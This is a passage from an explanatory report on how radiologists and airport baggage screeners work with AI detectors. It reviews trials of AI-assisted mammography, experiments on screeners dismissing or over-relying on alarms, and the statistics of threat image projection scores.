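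### Why the newer systems did better

The old and new studies differ in the detector, in the division of the work and in the comparison.

| Study | Arrangement with the machine | Compared with | Randomised? | Change in cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman and colleagues | One reader with old prompts | One reader | No | None |
| British trial of 2008 | One reader with old prompts | Two readers | Yes, but nearly all women had both | None |
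| MASAI | One reader, or two at a score of 10 | Two readers | Yes | +29% |
| PRAIM | Two readers, at least one using AI | Two readers | No | +18%, adjusted |
| ScreenTrustCAD | One reader and an independent machine | Two readers | No, same women throughout | +4% |

An easier comparison can't explain the new success, because the comparison became harder. In MASAI, a machine and usually one reader found more cancers than two readers did, whereas the old American software failed to improve on one reader. The British trial also used two readers as its comparison, and the old software only matched them. But double reading varies between trials. In MASAI's control group, the second radiologist could see the first one's decision, which probably makes the second opinion less useful. The group's recall rate was also only 1.9%, which may have left more borderline cancers for a machine to catch, as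 in the British trial.

A better detector is clearly part of the answer. In MASAI's interim analysis, the 7% of examinations that the new software singled out contained 85% of the cancers, while the old software put prompts on the mammograms of most healthy women as well as most women with cancer. Transpara's training images also included cancers that radiologists had overlooked on earlier mammograms, which may make its errors less like theirs. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a reader study that used a modern system in the old way, as an aid to a single reader. Sensitivity rose from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%, so d′ rose from 1.69 to 1.89. In the study of 120 old mammograms, the old software had barely changed d′. This suggests that a better detector helps even when nothing else changes, although laboratory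 results for CAD have predicted clinical results poorly before.

It is harder to say how much the new division of work added. Some of it isn't new, since MASAI's radiologists read first and switched on the marks afterwards, as ImageChecker's instructions required in 1998. The new parts are the sorting, the score in view during reading and the much smaller number of marks. MASAI tested them only together, along with a new detector. No one could have tried the same sorting with the old software.

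Hernström and colleagues think that MASAI may have gained more than ScreenTrustCAD because its radiologists could see the software's output while reading. But the two studies also differed in their software, mammography machines and hospitals. A trial could separate these influences by giving three groups of readers the same software, one with marks only, one with sorting only and one with both.

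The size of the gain is also less certain than MASAI's confidence interval implies. The interval accounts for variation among women but not among radiologists, and all 16 radiologists in MASAI worked at one unit. Most were experienced, they knew which group they were reading for, and two were investigators in the trial. A meta-analysis of 13 studies with about a million examinations found almost no average gain in detection over double reading (ratio 1.01, confidence interval 0.96 to 1.07; Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026, in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*). Some of those studies were retrospective, which tends to underestimate the machine's detection because women whom only the machine would have flagged did not get biopsies. Even so, equal detection with less reading is a safer expectation for a new service than 29% more cancers detected.

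Results with one product may not carry over to another, or even to the same product elsewhere. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work from 2015 to 2025, reports an average area under the ROC curve of 0.89 for AI alone, with a predicted range of 0.73 to 0.96 for a new study. Dembrower and colleagues used old images from two local hospitals to set a threshold meant to detect 2% more cancers. It detected 4% more, an error that happened to be favorable. They warn that hospitals have no standard procedure for noticing when a system's performance drifts.

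Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful automation bias in the MASAI trial, but they expect the risk of over-reliance to grow if radiologists come to regard the software as safe, as may have happened with the AI for blood clots in the lungs. The trial's radiologists recalled only 39% of the women with the highest scores, so they were still often overruling the machine.

As of January 2026, according to Allegretto, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI in mammography screening to have reported results. An American trial called PRISM should help to separate the effect of the detector from the effect of the division of work. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA to lead $16 million national study on artificial intelligence*, PRISM will test Transpara, the software used in MASAI. UCLA Health gives a target of about 400,000 mammograms over two years at six medical centres. Each centre will keep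 its usual way of working, and a computer will randomly assign each mammogram to reading with or without AI. American radiologists normally read alone, so PRISM will repeat the comparison that the old CAD systems failed, but with random assignment and a modern detector. A gain in PRISM would show that the better detector helps without any sorting. If there is no gain, the division of work would look more important, although most of the PRISM images will be three-dimensional, which could also affect the result.

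## What a baggage screener should do with a machine alarm

In the MASAI trial, the machine's score determined how many radiologists read a mammogram, but only people could recall a woman. Many airports give the machine more authority. In most countries that use automated explosives detection for cabin baggage, an alarm alone is enough to send a bag to be searched, according to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021). Elsewhere, a screener first looks at the marked area and decides whether the alarm is genuine. Manufacturers now offer systems that show screeners only the bags that raise an alarm.

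The Center for Adaptive Security Research and Applications (CASRA) in Zurich does research and sells training software to airports. Its researchers and their university colleagues ran all the experiments described below that used professional screeners. Simulating the detectors let them control which bags raised an alarm. No other group has yet confirmed most of the results.

### Material and shape

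An explosives detector uses the X-ray image to estimate which materials a bag contains, and draws a red frame around anything that could be explosive. It is not designed to detect knives. A prohibited-item detector is newer and uses deep learning to recognise objects by their shape. CASRA's *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023) covers ten companies that make these detectors. Essentially all of their systems could detect guns, knives and other sharp objects, and some could also detect hand grenades, e-cigarettes or power banks.

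Shape detectors may miss a knife that lies at an awkward angle or behind something dense, and may mistake a metal bag support for a blade. Computed tomography (CT) scanners make such misses less likely. Smiths Detection's *Next major advance in checkpoint security* explains that they combine hundreds of images, taken from slightly different angles, into a three-dimensional image, though CASRA notes that this image has a lower resolution.

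A complete bomb has a battery, a trigger, a detonator and an explosive charge, usually joined by wires, and well-trained screeners recognise these parts. A block of explosive on its own lacks the other parts and often looks like a harmless organic mass. Someone could carry it through the checkpoint and add the rest afterwards. A bomb inside a laptop is also hard to recognise, because the laptop conceals the bomb's parts. An explosives detector helps most in these two cases, where a screener can see little that looks wrong.

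### Clear the alarm or search the bag

In on-screen alarm resolution, the screener examines the area the machine marked and either clears the bag or sends it to a colleague, who opens it or tests it for traces of explosive. Under an automated decision, every bag with an alarm goes to that colleague. On-screen clearing reduces the number of searches but lets the screener overrule a correct alarm.

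Whether a checkpoint can search every alarmed bag depends on the detector's false alarm rate. Detectors that X-ray a bag from several angles have typically marked 75% to 90% of explosives and 6% to 20% of harmless bags. A checkpoint can't practically search one bag in five, but computer simulations that CASRA cites suggest it could search one in 20 without extra staff. Airports and manufacturers expected in 2020 that CT scanners would bring false alarms down to that level, and the scanners may already have done so.

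Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, compared the two arrangements. They concluded that wide use of explosives detectors would increase detection, and that airports should consider the automated decision instead of on-screen clearing. In later experiments, the Swiss researchers studied more closely what screeners do with alarms.

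### When screeners dismiss true alarms

*Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) tested 122 airport screeners with three simulated explosives detectors. The first resembled the detectors then in use. The second had a stricter threshold, so it raised fewer alarms, both true and false. The third represented an airport that uses the first detector on only a quarter of its bags. The table gives the detectors' settings and the share of alarms that screeners accepted, with d′ calculated from the hit and false alarm rates.

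| Simulated detector | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Share of alarms that were correct | Share of alarms that screeners accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current type | 86% | 20% | 1.92 | 30% | 28% |
| Stricter threshold | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 50% | 48% |
| On for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 0.84 | 30% | 32% |

Screeners found between 79% and 88% of complete bombs whichever detector they had, so even the best detector added little. They did much worse on bare explosives, where the first two detectors helped a great deal. But with the current type, screeners dismissed about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, so they would have found more by accepting every alarm.

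Hügli and colleagues call this a cry-wolf effect, in which people who have heard many false alarms stop responding. They point out that screeners accepted more alarms when more were correct, and the last two columns match closely. But a screener who judged every alarm perfectly would also accept exactly the share that was correct, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. The dismissed alarms on bare explosives are better evidence of a problem, though some screeners may have dismissed them because they saw only a harmless-looking mass in the frame, not because earlier false alarms had made them trust the alarms less.

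The researchers advise airports to give screeners clear instructions on how to respond to alarms whenever fewer than half are correct, which in practice is the case at every airport. CASRA estimates that explosives appear in 1% to 2% of X-ray images at a checkpoint, and nearly all of these are simulated threats that the airport or its auditors introduced. If 1% of images contain explosives, only 4% of the first detector's alarms would be correct, and 11% of the second's. A detector with a 90% hit rate would then need a false alarm rate below 1% for half of its alarms to be correct.

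### Bombs inside electronic devices

Many airports want passengers to leave laptops in their bags, because this speeds up the queue. European rules allow it where the explosives detector meets a certain standard. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, tested how well screeners then find bombs built into electronic devices. (Huegli and Hügli are the same person.)

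The researchers randomly assigned 100 screeners from one airport to three groups and analysed the results of 98. The first group saw the devices in separate trays without a detector, the second saw them in separate trays with a detector, and the third saw them inside bags with a detector. Each screener judged 384 images and had up to 15 seconds for each. Sixteen images contained a bomb, and others contained a gun or a knife. The detector marked 12 of the 16 bombs and 34 harmless images. Before the test, they told screeners the detector's hit and false alarm rates and let them practise on 56 images with feedback.

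| | Devices in trays, with detector | Devices in bags, with detector |
|---|---|---|
| Marked bombs that screeners reported | 58% | 46% |
| Harmless marked images that screeners reported | 13% | 8% |
| Unmarked bombs that screeners reported | 40% | 18% |
| Harmless unmarked images that screeners reported | 9% | 3% |

When devices were in trays, screeners found more bombs with the detector than without it, but their false alarm rate nearly doubled, so some of the gain may have come from screeners being more willing to report a bag. Both groups with the detector found fewer bombs than the detector did alone. By the rates in the table, the detector found 12 of the 16 bombs, while screeners using it found about 8.6 when devices were in trays and 6.2 when they were in bags.

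Screeners seem to have dismissed more true alarms when bags contained devices mainly because they were more reluctant to report anything. Huegli and colleagues think the screeners had more trouble recognising true alarms, but among marked images, the d′ between bombs and harmless items was about 1.3 in both groups, so screeners seem to have told true alarms from false ones equally well. The drop from 13% to 8% was not statistically significant, however, so they may also have been somewhat worse at telling them apart. If reluctance was the main cause, telling screeners to search every alarmed bag would address it directly, while more practice at judging the images might not.

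The next table estimates the effect such an instruction would have had, assuming that a search always finds the bomb and that screeners would have judged the unmarked images as they did.

| | Bombs found, of 16 | Harmless images sent for search, of 336 |
|---|---|---|
| Trays, screener clears alarms | 8.6 | 32 |
| Trays, every alarm leads to a search | 13.6 | 61 |
| Bags, screener clears alarms | 6.2 | 12 |
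| Bags, every alarm leads to a search | 12.7 | 43 |

In the experiment, searching every alarmed bag would have required five or six extra searches for each extra bomb found. That ratio depends on the prevalence of bombs, which was 4.2%. If one bag in a million contained a bomb like these, the ratio would be about 200,000 to one. An airport may still accept that, because a search takes minutes and a missed bomb could destroy an aircraft, but it could hardly justify so many searches to find a forgotten pair of scissors.

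Huegli and colleagues recommend letting passengers leave devices in their bags, provided every alarmed bag is searched. They also want screeners to keep inspecting every image, because the detector misses some bombs. Screeners missed 60% of the unmarked bombs in trays and 82% of those in bags, and the researchers blame over-reliance on the detector. Their design does not establish this, because no group saw devices in bags without a detector, so those bombs may simply have been too hard to see. Each screener also saw only four unmarked bombs, so the result could depend heavily on which four they were.

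### A false alarm and a knife elsewhere

An explosives detector can also affect the search for things it isn't designed to find. If it marks a harmless jar, the screener may clear the jar and overlook a knife in the same bag. In an earlier experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan, students missed most of the knives when the machine had marked the wrong place.

Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 professional screeners and analysed the results of 99. Each judged 534 images, of which 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. In every group, the detector marked 48 of the bombs and made 32 false marks. For one group, all the false marks were on harmless bags. For another, they were all miscues, 16 in bags with a gun and 16 in bags with a knife. The last group saw equal numbers of both errors.

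Screeners who saw miscues found about 8 percentage points fewer knives than those whose false marks were all on harmless bags. Miscues had less effect on the detection of guns, which are larger and vary less in shape. All three groups found 90% to 93% of the bombs. Huegli and colleagues suggest that some screeners stopped searching once they had dealt with the mark.

There is reason to doubt this result. Miscues affected half of the knives in one group and only a quarter in the mixed group, yet both groups found about equally few knives. If miscues alone were responsible, the loss in the mixed group should have been about half as large. Huegli and colleagues think the mixture of errors was harder to adapt to. But the mixed group also found fewer guns than the group without miscues, and slightly fewer bombs, so it may have contained weaker screeners. Comparing marked and unmarked knives within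 each group would help settle this.

The effect would probably be small in normal operation, where miscues are much rarer. In the group with only miscues, detection fell by 8 points across all knives, which means it fell by 16 points on the marked half if the unmarked half was unaffected. A detector with a 7% false alarm rate would put a misplaced mark on about 7% of the bags with knives. This would reduce overall knife detection by about one point. Huegli and colleagues expect a stronger effect at real checkpoints because targets are rarer there, but their experiment did not test this.

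The paper recommends searching every bag that triggers an alarm. A miscue could then help, because a bag with an unnoticed knife would go to a second screener, who would probably find the knife if the search covered the whole bag. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34* instead advises screeners to inspect the entire image after an alarm. This is sensible but may not be enough. In the experiment, screeners who saw miscues found fewer knives even though the researchers had told them that a mark could be false while a gun or knife lay elsewhere.

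### Alarms for knives and guns

The case for searching every alarmed bag is strongest for explosives, because screeners often cannot check those alarms by eye. But they can often tell whether an object is a knife once a machine has drawn a frame around it. On-screen clearing may therefore work better for prohibited-item alarms than for explosives alarms, although the students who searched for knives in the 2022 simulated baggage experiments made poor use of their aid.

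Zhou's metro experiment had 18 students look for guns, knives, scissors and cutters to test whether graded alarms help people judge such items. The binary alarms were "Danger" and "Safe", and the graded ones added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for cases where the system was less confident.

At 90% reliability, the students did worse with graded alarms than the machine did alone (a d′ of 1.87 against 2.56), but with binary alarms they reached about 2.84. A student who reported every "Danger" and "Warning" and passed the rest would have matched the machine. Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused confusion and added little useful information when the system was nearly always right. At 70% and 80% reliability, the students' performance did not differ significantly between the two kinds of alarm.

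The comparison at 90% reliability included six people, but each of them used both kinds of alarm, so differences in skill can't explain the result. A different six worked at each reliability level, which makes the apparent trend across levels much less certain. Untrained people in other search experiments did better with graded marks than with plain ones, so Zhou's result is a reason to test any graded display with the screeners who will use it, but not a good enough reason to avoid graded marks.

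Explaining the machine to screeners is another possible remedy. Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi (2025), in *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening*, randomly gave 33 screeners either basic or detailed information about a prohibited-item detector. The screeners then took a knowledge test and tried to explain the detector's correct and incorrect suggestions on X-ray images. Those with detailed information knew more facts, but their explanations were no better and they did not trust the detector more.

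With about 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also measured understanding and trust, which may not predict detection. In the 2022 experiment with electronic devices, trust ratings were not significantly related to how often screeners followed the detector. Staufer and colleagues suggest that screeners may need to discuss examples of the detector's decisions or practise with it. CASRA has used eye-tracking to study how prohibited-item detectors change the way security officers search an image, but has not yet published its findings.

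### What official tests establish

Most available detection rates for commercial prohibited-item detectors come from the companies that sell them. In CASRA's survey, the companies that disclosed figures reported detecting over 80% of nearly every type of item, and often over 90%, with slightly higher rates for guns than for knives. The false alarm rates they reported ranged from almost zero to 10% and averaged below 5%. Each company used its own set of items, so readers cannot tell from these figures which system is better. Two of the ten entries also used information from an earlier survey in 2021.

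Independent testing in Europe goes through the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental organisation. ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* describes a laboratory programme in which test centres check equipment against a common performance standard. ECAC publishes a list of the products that pass.

In April 2026, Smiths Detection (2026) announced ECAC "certification" for a prohibited-item detector that runs on its HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX scanner. ECAC's official list, updated on 28 July, has an entry dated 10 April confirming that the detector met Standard 1 (ECAC 2026). The only other entry, dated 7 January, is for SeeTrue's software on Analogic and Rapiscan scanners. By comparison, ECAC's list of explosives detectors for cabin baggage is 32 pages long (ECAC 2026).

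ECAC states that each member state remains responsible for certifying or approving equipment, and that its own evaluation does neither. A pass does make a product automatically eligible for European Union approval and the "EU Stamp" marking. The pass applies only to the listed combination of scanner, software version and trays, so a new version of the software needs a new decision. The list shows that a detector met the standard, but it gives no detection or false alarm rates, so an airport can't tell by how much. A laboratory test of the equipment also can't show what screeners will do with its alarms.

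### Showing screeners only the alarms

Smiths Detection says its listing clears the way for alarm-only screening, in which operators review only images that trigger an alarm. This requires two detectors, one for explosives and one for prohibited items. SeeTrue, for example, describes combining its software with explosives detection that meets C3, the most demanding of three European standards.

Each country's aviation authority decides whether to allow this practice, so no approval yet covers all of Europe. Smiths Detection reports that its system had earlier approvals in the Netherlands and Germany, and SeeTrue reports a Dutch approval from April 2025. These are the manufacturers' own accounts, and ECAC's list does not show which airports may skip the other images. The United States could eventually allow the practice too, since its Transportation Security Administration joined ECAC's testing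 programme in June 2025, but joining does not by itself change what American checkpoints may do.

Alarm-only screening could save a lot of work. If each detector falsely marked 5% of bags, and did so independently, screeners would look at about one bag in ten. But they would miss every threat that neither detector marked. In the 2025 experiment, the detector marked 75% of the bombs, while screeners who saw every image found at least 90%. Even if they accepted every correct alarm, they must have found at least 60% of the unmarked bombs, which alarm-only screening would have missed. In the 2022 experiment with devices in bags, screeners found only 18% of the unmarked bombs, so hiding those images would have made them miss less than one additional bomb in 16.

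Detectors that meet C3 are probably better than the ones in these simulations, which would make the loss smaller. But the loss also depends on what passengers carry. Smiths Detection's system flags "defined prohibited items", so a weapon outside that definition might raise no alarm. A screener who sees every image has at least a chance of noticing something odd.

Alarm-only screening also departs from the Swiss researchers' recommendation that every alarmed bag be searched and every image inspected. Under SeeTrue's arrangement, an operator reviews the alerts on the scanner's screen and can still dismiss a true alarm. An airport that adopts alarm-only screening with on-screen clearing would therefore keep that risk, and its screeners would also lose the chance to catch threats that the detectors miss. To reduce the risk of dismissed alarms, the airport could search every bag that triggers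 an explosives alarm and let screeners clear only alarms for knives and other recognisable shapes. To measure how often the detectors miss threats, it could continue to show screeners a random sample of images of unmarked bags, including some with simulated threats because real ones are so rare.

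## Measuring screeners at work with projected threat images

Airports already use threat image projection (TIP), which shows screeners simulated threats during ordinary work and keeps a running count of how many each screener finds. The count is good enough to compare screeners if the images are hard enough and each screener has seen one or two hundred of them. It overstates the share of real threats that a screener would find, and by itself it does not show how much the screener relies on a detector.

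### From a stored image to a score

The main evidence on TIP scores comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, who analysed four years of records from cabin baggage screening at a European airport. TIP worked there as follows:

1. Each type of X-ray machine had a library of about 1,000 images of threats without a bag around them. Every threat appeared in four images, from different angles. About 60% of the images showed homemade bombs.
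2. The software picked a threat at random and projected it onto the image of a passenger's bag, at a random position. It did this for 2.9% of bags. Airports generally use a rate between 1% and 4%.
3. The screener examined the combined image like any other and pressed a button if it seemed to contain something prohibited.
4. A message told the screener at once whether the threat was a projection. If it was, the screener examined the bag again without it. If it was not, staff searched the real bag or tested it for traces of explosive.
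5. The system recorded each projection as a hit or a miss. The screener's score was the hit rate over a period, often six months.

At many European airports, screeners whose hit rate for projected threats falls below a minimum must take further training and pass an image test before they screen bags again, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

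### Why cabin screeners have no false alarm rate

A cabin screener sits beside the belt and can see the passengers and their bags, so an image of a bag that isn't there would reveal the test. Hold baggage screeners often work where they can't see the suitcases, so the software can show them a prepared image of a whole bag with the threat already in it.

Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, studied both kinds. Their hold baggage library combined each of 64 bombs with eight bags of increasing difficulty, and included every bag without its bomb. These bomb-free bags were known to be harmless, so any alarm on one was a false alarm.

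With cabin TIP, an airport cannot be sure that rejecting a bag with no projection is a false alarm. The bag may contain a real knife, which would make the rejection a hit. Buser and colleagues add that many rejections are for breaches of other rules, such as a bottle over the 100 ml limit. Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin system also did not record the bags that screeners correctly passed. Hofer and Schwaninger suggested recording real finds separately, so that an airport could subtract them from the other rejections.

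An airport cannot tell a skilled screener from one who rejects bags readily unless it knows their false alarm rates. In Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin data, screeners' rejection rates for bags without a projected threat ranged from 0% to 19%. Suppose two screeners are equally good at telling threats from harmless items, with a d′ of 2.5. One has a false alarm rate of 4% and finds 77% of the projected threats, while the other has a rate of 12% and finds 91%. An airport that sees only the hit rates might send the first screener for extra training in recognising threats, even though the two differ only in how readily they reject bags.

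### Motivation and rare threats

Measurement is one of three reasons for using TIP. Another is to motivate screeners by giving them regular feedback, which they otherwise lack. Research on work in general links feedback to motivation and performance, but none of the TIP studies described here compared screeners with and without TIP.

Airports also use TIP to counter the tendency to miss rare targets. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered displays for a tool and found they did much worse when the tool seldom appeared. The radiologists who missed more cancers in routine work than in a test session may have shown the same effect.

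People who search for rare targets typically make fewer hits and fewer false alarms. Cox (2026) explains in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that this suggests they demand stronger evidence before saying yes and give up sooner when they have found nothing. By the rule given earlier for the best criterion, an observer who considers both errors equally bad should demand evidence of about a million to one if one bag in a million contains a threat. At a prevalence of 2.9%, evidence of 33 to one is enough. Screeners who cannot tell a projected bomb from a real one have to apply the same criterion to both, so TIP should help them catch real bombs too.

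However, TIP makes threats common only as a group. With about 250 threats in a library and a projection rate of 2.9%, each threat appears in roughly one bag in 8,600. The rarity of a particular item seems to matter too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players may have missed the rarest items partly because they knew them less well or found them harder to see.

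In laboratory searches, planting targets and giving feedback reduces misses, but mainly for the kind of target planted. If 60% of an airport's projected threat images show bombs, the images may therefore do less to keep screeners alert to knives, and little to keep them alert to a type of weapon that none of the images show.

### How many projections does a score need?

Buser and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 projections shown to 728 screeners between July 2015 and June 2019. Projections appeared in 2.9% of bags, which implies about 41 million bags in total. With so many projections, the airport's average hit rate has almost no chance error, but an individual's score still does, because one screener may get a gun on an almost empty tray while another gets a knife behind a laptop.

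Test theory treats each observed score as a true score plus a random error. The reliability of the score is the share of the differences between people that comes from their true scores:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

Reliability runs from 0, where the differences between screeners are pure luck, to 1, where luck plays no part. To estimate it, Buser and colleagues sorted each screener's projections by date, grouped them into consecutive pairs, and split each pair at random between two halves. They then calculated every screener's hit rate in each half and correlated the two rates across screeners. If the scores reflect skill, screeners who do well in one half should also do well in the other. Buser and colleagues repeated this with new random splits 10,000 times and averaged the results.

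The correlation gives the reliability of only half the data, and more data would be more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula states by how much. Suppose a test has reliability r₁, and take the total variance of its scores as 1, so that the true variance is r₁ and the error variance is 1 − r₁. A test k times as long leaves the true variance unchanged and divides the error variance by k. Its reliability is therefore

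r₂ = r₁ / [r₁ + (1 − r₁)/k] = k r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) r₁]

The same formula can be written as r₂/(1 − r₂) = k × r₁/(1 − r₁), which means that the ratio of true variance to error variance grows in proportion to the number of projections. An airport that knows the reliability for one number of projections can work out how many projections it needs to reach a given reliability.

Buser and colleagues report that a reliability of 0.7 required 125 projections per screener, averaged over the eight half-year periods. The next table gives the other two requirements, calculated from that figure with the formula.

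| Reliability r | r/(1 − r) | Projections needed, calculated from the first row | Average that Buser and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.33 | – | 125 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 214 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 482 | 481 |

The close match confirms their arithmetic but is not evidence for the formula, because they used the formula to produce these figures. The evidence comes from their direct measurements of the correlation with 5 to 50 projections in each half, which lay close to the curve that the formula predicted from the value at 25. The requirement of 481 projections is an extrapolation far beyond that range.

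By these figures, a score based on 54 projections has a reliability of 0.5, meaning that half of the variance in screeners' scores is due to luck. The average screener saw 345 projections in six months, which gives a reliability of 0.87. Many projections are needed because the screeners' true hit rates were so similar. If the average hit rate was about 90%, a reliability of 0.5 at 54 projections implies that the true rates had a standard deviation of only about four percentage points.

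Buser and colleagues cite textbook advice that a reliability of 0.7 is enough for comparing groups or for a first impression of a person. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory training, it should be at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. The share of screeners who had seen too few projections for a reliability of 0.8 was 25% in the first half-year and 82% in the last.

Even a reliable score is not very precise. A screener with a true hit rate of 80% who sees 214 projections will usually score between 75% and 85%. An airport that sets its minimum at 78% would often send such a screener for training by chance.

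### When nearly everyone scores above 90%

The number of projections needed for a reliability of 0.7 doubled over the four years, from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last. The average hit rate was below 90% for the first five half-years and then rose above it. Buser and colleagues attributed the loss of reliability to a ceiling effect, in which so many people score near the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish good screeners from very good ones.

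Reliability falls near the maximum score because the differences between screeners shrink faster than the random error does. Suppose two screeners are 0.3 apart on the z scale used to calculate d′. With moderately hard images, they might score 85% and 91%; with easier images, they would score 95% and 97%. The gap between them falls by about 60%, but the random error in the score falls by only about 40%.

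Screeners may have improved through experience, training or better selection. They may also have become familiar with the images, because the airport replaced as few as 10% of them a year. A screener who saw 345 projections every half-year for four years would have seen 2,760, from two libraries of about 1,000 images each. If the libraries contained different threats and the airport replaced none of them, each image would have come up once or twice and each threat five or six times. A screener could get to know some of the threats that way, but could hardly memorise the images, which were also projected onto a different bag each time.

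Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or just more familiar with the images. An airport could try to find out by comparing hit rates on new and old images of similar threats in the same months. If screeners have become more skilled, they should do better on both.

Their remedy for the ceiling effect is to watch the average hit rate and, as it approaches 90%, replace the images that nearly everyone finds. An airport can also raise the projection rate or judge screeners over a longer period. Replacing easy images lowers scores even if no screener has become worse, so the airport would also have to reset its minimum score.

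Hofer and Schwaninger had found the same problem twenty years earlier, with much worse results. For 333 cabin screeners, the correlation between hit rates on odd and even days was 0.19 with one month of data and only 0.33 with seven. Correlations between successive periods of one to three months ranged from 0.32 to 0.58. For 74 hold baggage screeners, the odd–even correlation was 0.70 with one month of data and 0.94 with sixteen.

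Their cabin screeners had already practised with the same library for several weeks, and nearly all of them scored close to the maximum. The hold baggage library was harder, and its prepared images had a fixed difficulty, whereas a threat that is inserted at random into a real bag may be plainly visible or almost hidden. The data do not show how much each of these differences mattered.

Hofer and Schwaninger did not correct their correlations for splitting the data in half. With the Spearman–Brown correction, the highest correlation for cabin baggage rises from 0.58 to 0.73, which is just acceptable for comparing groups. The odd–even correlation over seven months rises only to 0.50.

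The formula also fits those cabin data badly. Given a correlation of 0.19 for one month, it predicts 0.62 for seven months, but Hofer and Schwaninger found 0.33. The formula fitted well at the airport in the 2025 study, but other airports should check their own data before relying on a figure such as 125 projections.

### Comparing TIP scores with covert tests

A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting artificial images. The best available check is a covert test, in which an auditor tries to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues compared projected-image scores with covert test results at the same airport. They used only covert tests in which the item, usually a bomb, was in an X-rayed bag.

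They analysed 1,184 covert tests, in which screeners found the item 79% of the time. (The paper elsewhere gives 1,194 tests, and its counts by type of item add up to 1,483, so at least part of its description of the sample is wrong.) For each test, they calculated the screener's TIP hit rate from the six months before and after it. They then used a statistical model to estimate how the odds of finding the item changed with that hit rate, allowing for the type of item, the checkpoint, the X-ray machine and the difficulty of the test.

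Screeners with higher TIP scores were more likely to find the item. For each standard deviation increase in TIP hit rate, the odds of finding it were 1.46 times as high according to the paper's table (95% confidence interval about 1.25 to 1.72), and 1.48 times as high according to its text. The table's figure is probably right, because it follows from the model's coefficient of 0.381. If an average screener finds 79% of the items, one whose TIP score is a standard deviation higher would find about 85%, and one whose score is a standard deviation lower about 72%.

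That difference between screeners is useful, but the difficulty of the test mattered much more. When the threat was a gun and the other conditions were at the model's baseline, an average screener had an estimated 82% chance of success in the easiest tests and 35% in the hardest. Hindsight may explain part of this gap, because the airport's quality team reviewed each test's difficulty after learning the result, and a miss could have made a test look harder.

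Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2018), in *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment*, found weaker support for TIP. They were testing whether a modified mobile app could predict how well screeners perform at work, and they also compared TIP scores with covert test results. According to Buser and colleagues, the two had a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and were uncorrelated in a second, and Mitroff and colleagues concluded that the validity of TIP remained unclear.

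A low correlation would be likely even if TIP measured the right skill, because covert tests are too few to measure individuals well. The airport in the 2025 study had about 2.5 covert tests per screener in four years. An average screener given two tests would pass both 62% of the time. The highest correlation to expect between two measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If TIP scores had a reliability of 0.8 and covert test results 0.3, a perfect correlation between the underlying skills would appear as about 0.49.

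The 2025 result is the stronger evidence because Buser and colleagues had a large sample and modelled each test separately instead of giving every screener a covert test score. But it comes from one airport, and no other group has repeated it.

An airport needs both TIP and covert tests. Only TIP produces enough results to compare individuals, but covert tests can also cover hand searches and pat-downs. If projections are the only threats screeners meet, they may assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no projection. Buser and colleagues argue that frequent covert tests guard against this by keeping screeners expecting a real threat.

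### Misplaced bombs and easy bags

Screeners told interviewers that they sometimes recognised a projection because it looked wrong. In a 2022 study, Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images from an airport to find out how common this was. The screeners considered 34% of the images unrealistic in at least one of two ways. In 24%, the software had placed the threat badly, for example by putting a bomb through the solid heel of a shoe or at an odd angle to everything around it. In 26%, the scene was implausible, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it.

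Most of the problems were in images of loose items in a tray. Screeners judged 65% of these unrealistic, compared with 8% of the images with a threat in a bag. The overall figure may be somewhat higher than it would be in everyday work, because the screeners had just spent an hour learning about these faults. When the researchers asked more generally whether the threat looked artificial, the screeners agreed for only 14% of the images.

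An unrealistic image inflates the score only if it makes the threat easier to find. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* by having 83 other screeners search the same 600 images, with and without the projected threats. Screeners found threats at an odd angle more easily, but not threats that passed through another object. The researchers suggest that an odd angle draws attention before the screener has recognised anything, whereas a screener must already have noticed a bomb to see that it passes through a shoe.

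An odd angle lowered the miss rate for an image by an estimated 6.5 percentage points, but only about one image in six had this fault, so the effect on the airport's overall score was small. Without the fault, the overall miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. This estimate assumes that the model correctly separated the effect of the angle from other things that made an image easy, since the researchers did not vary the angle themselves.

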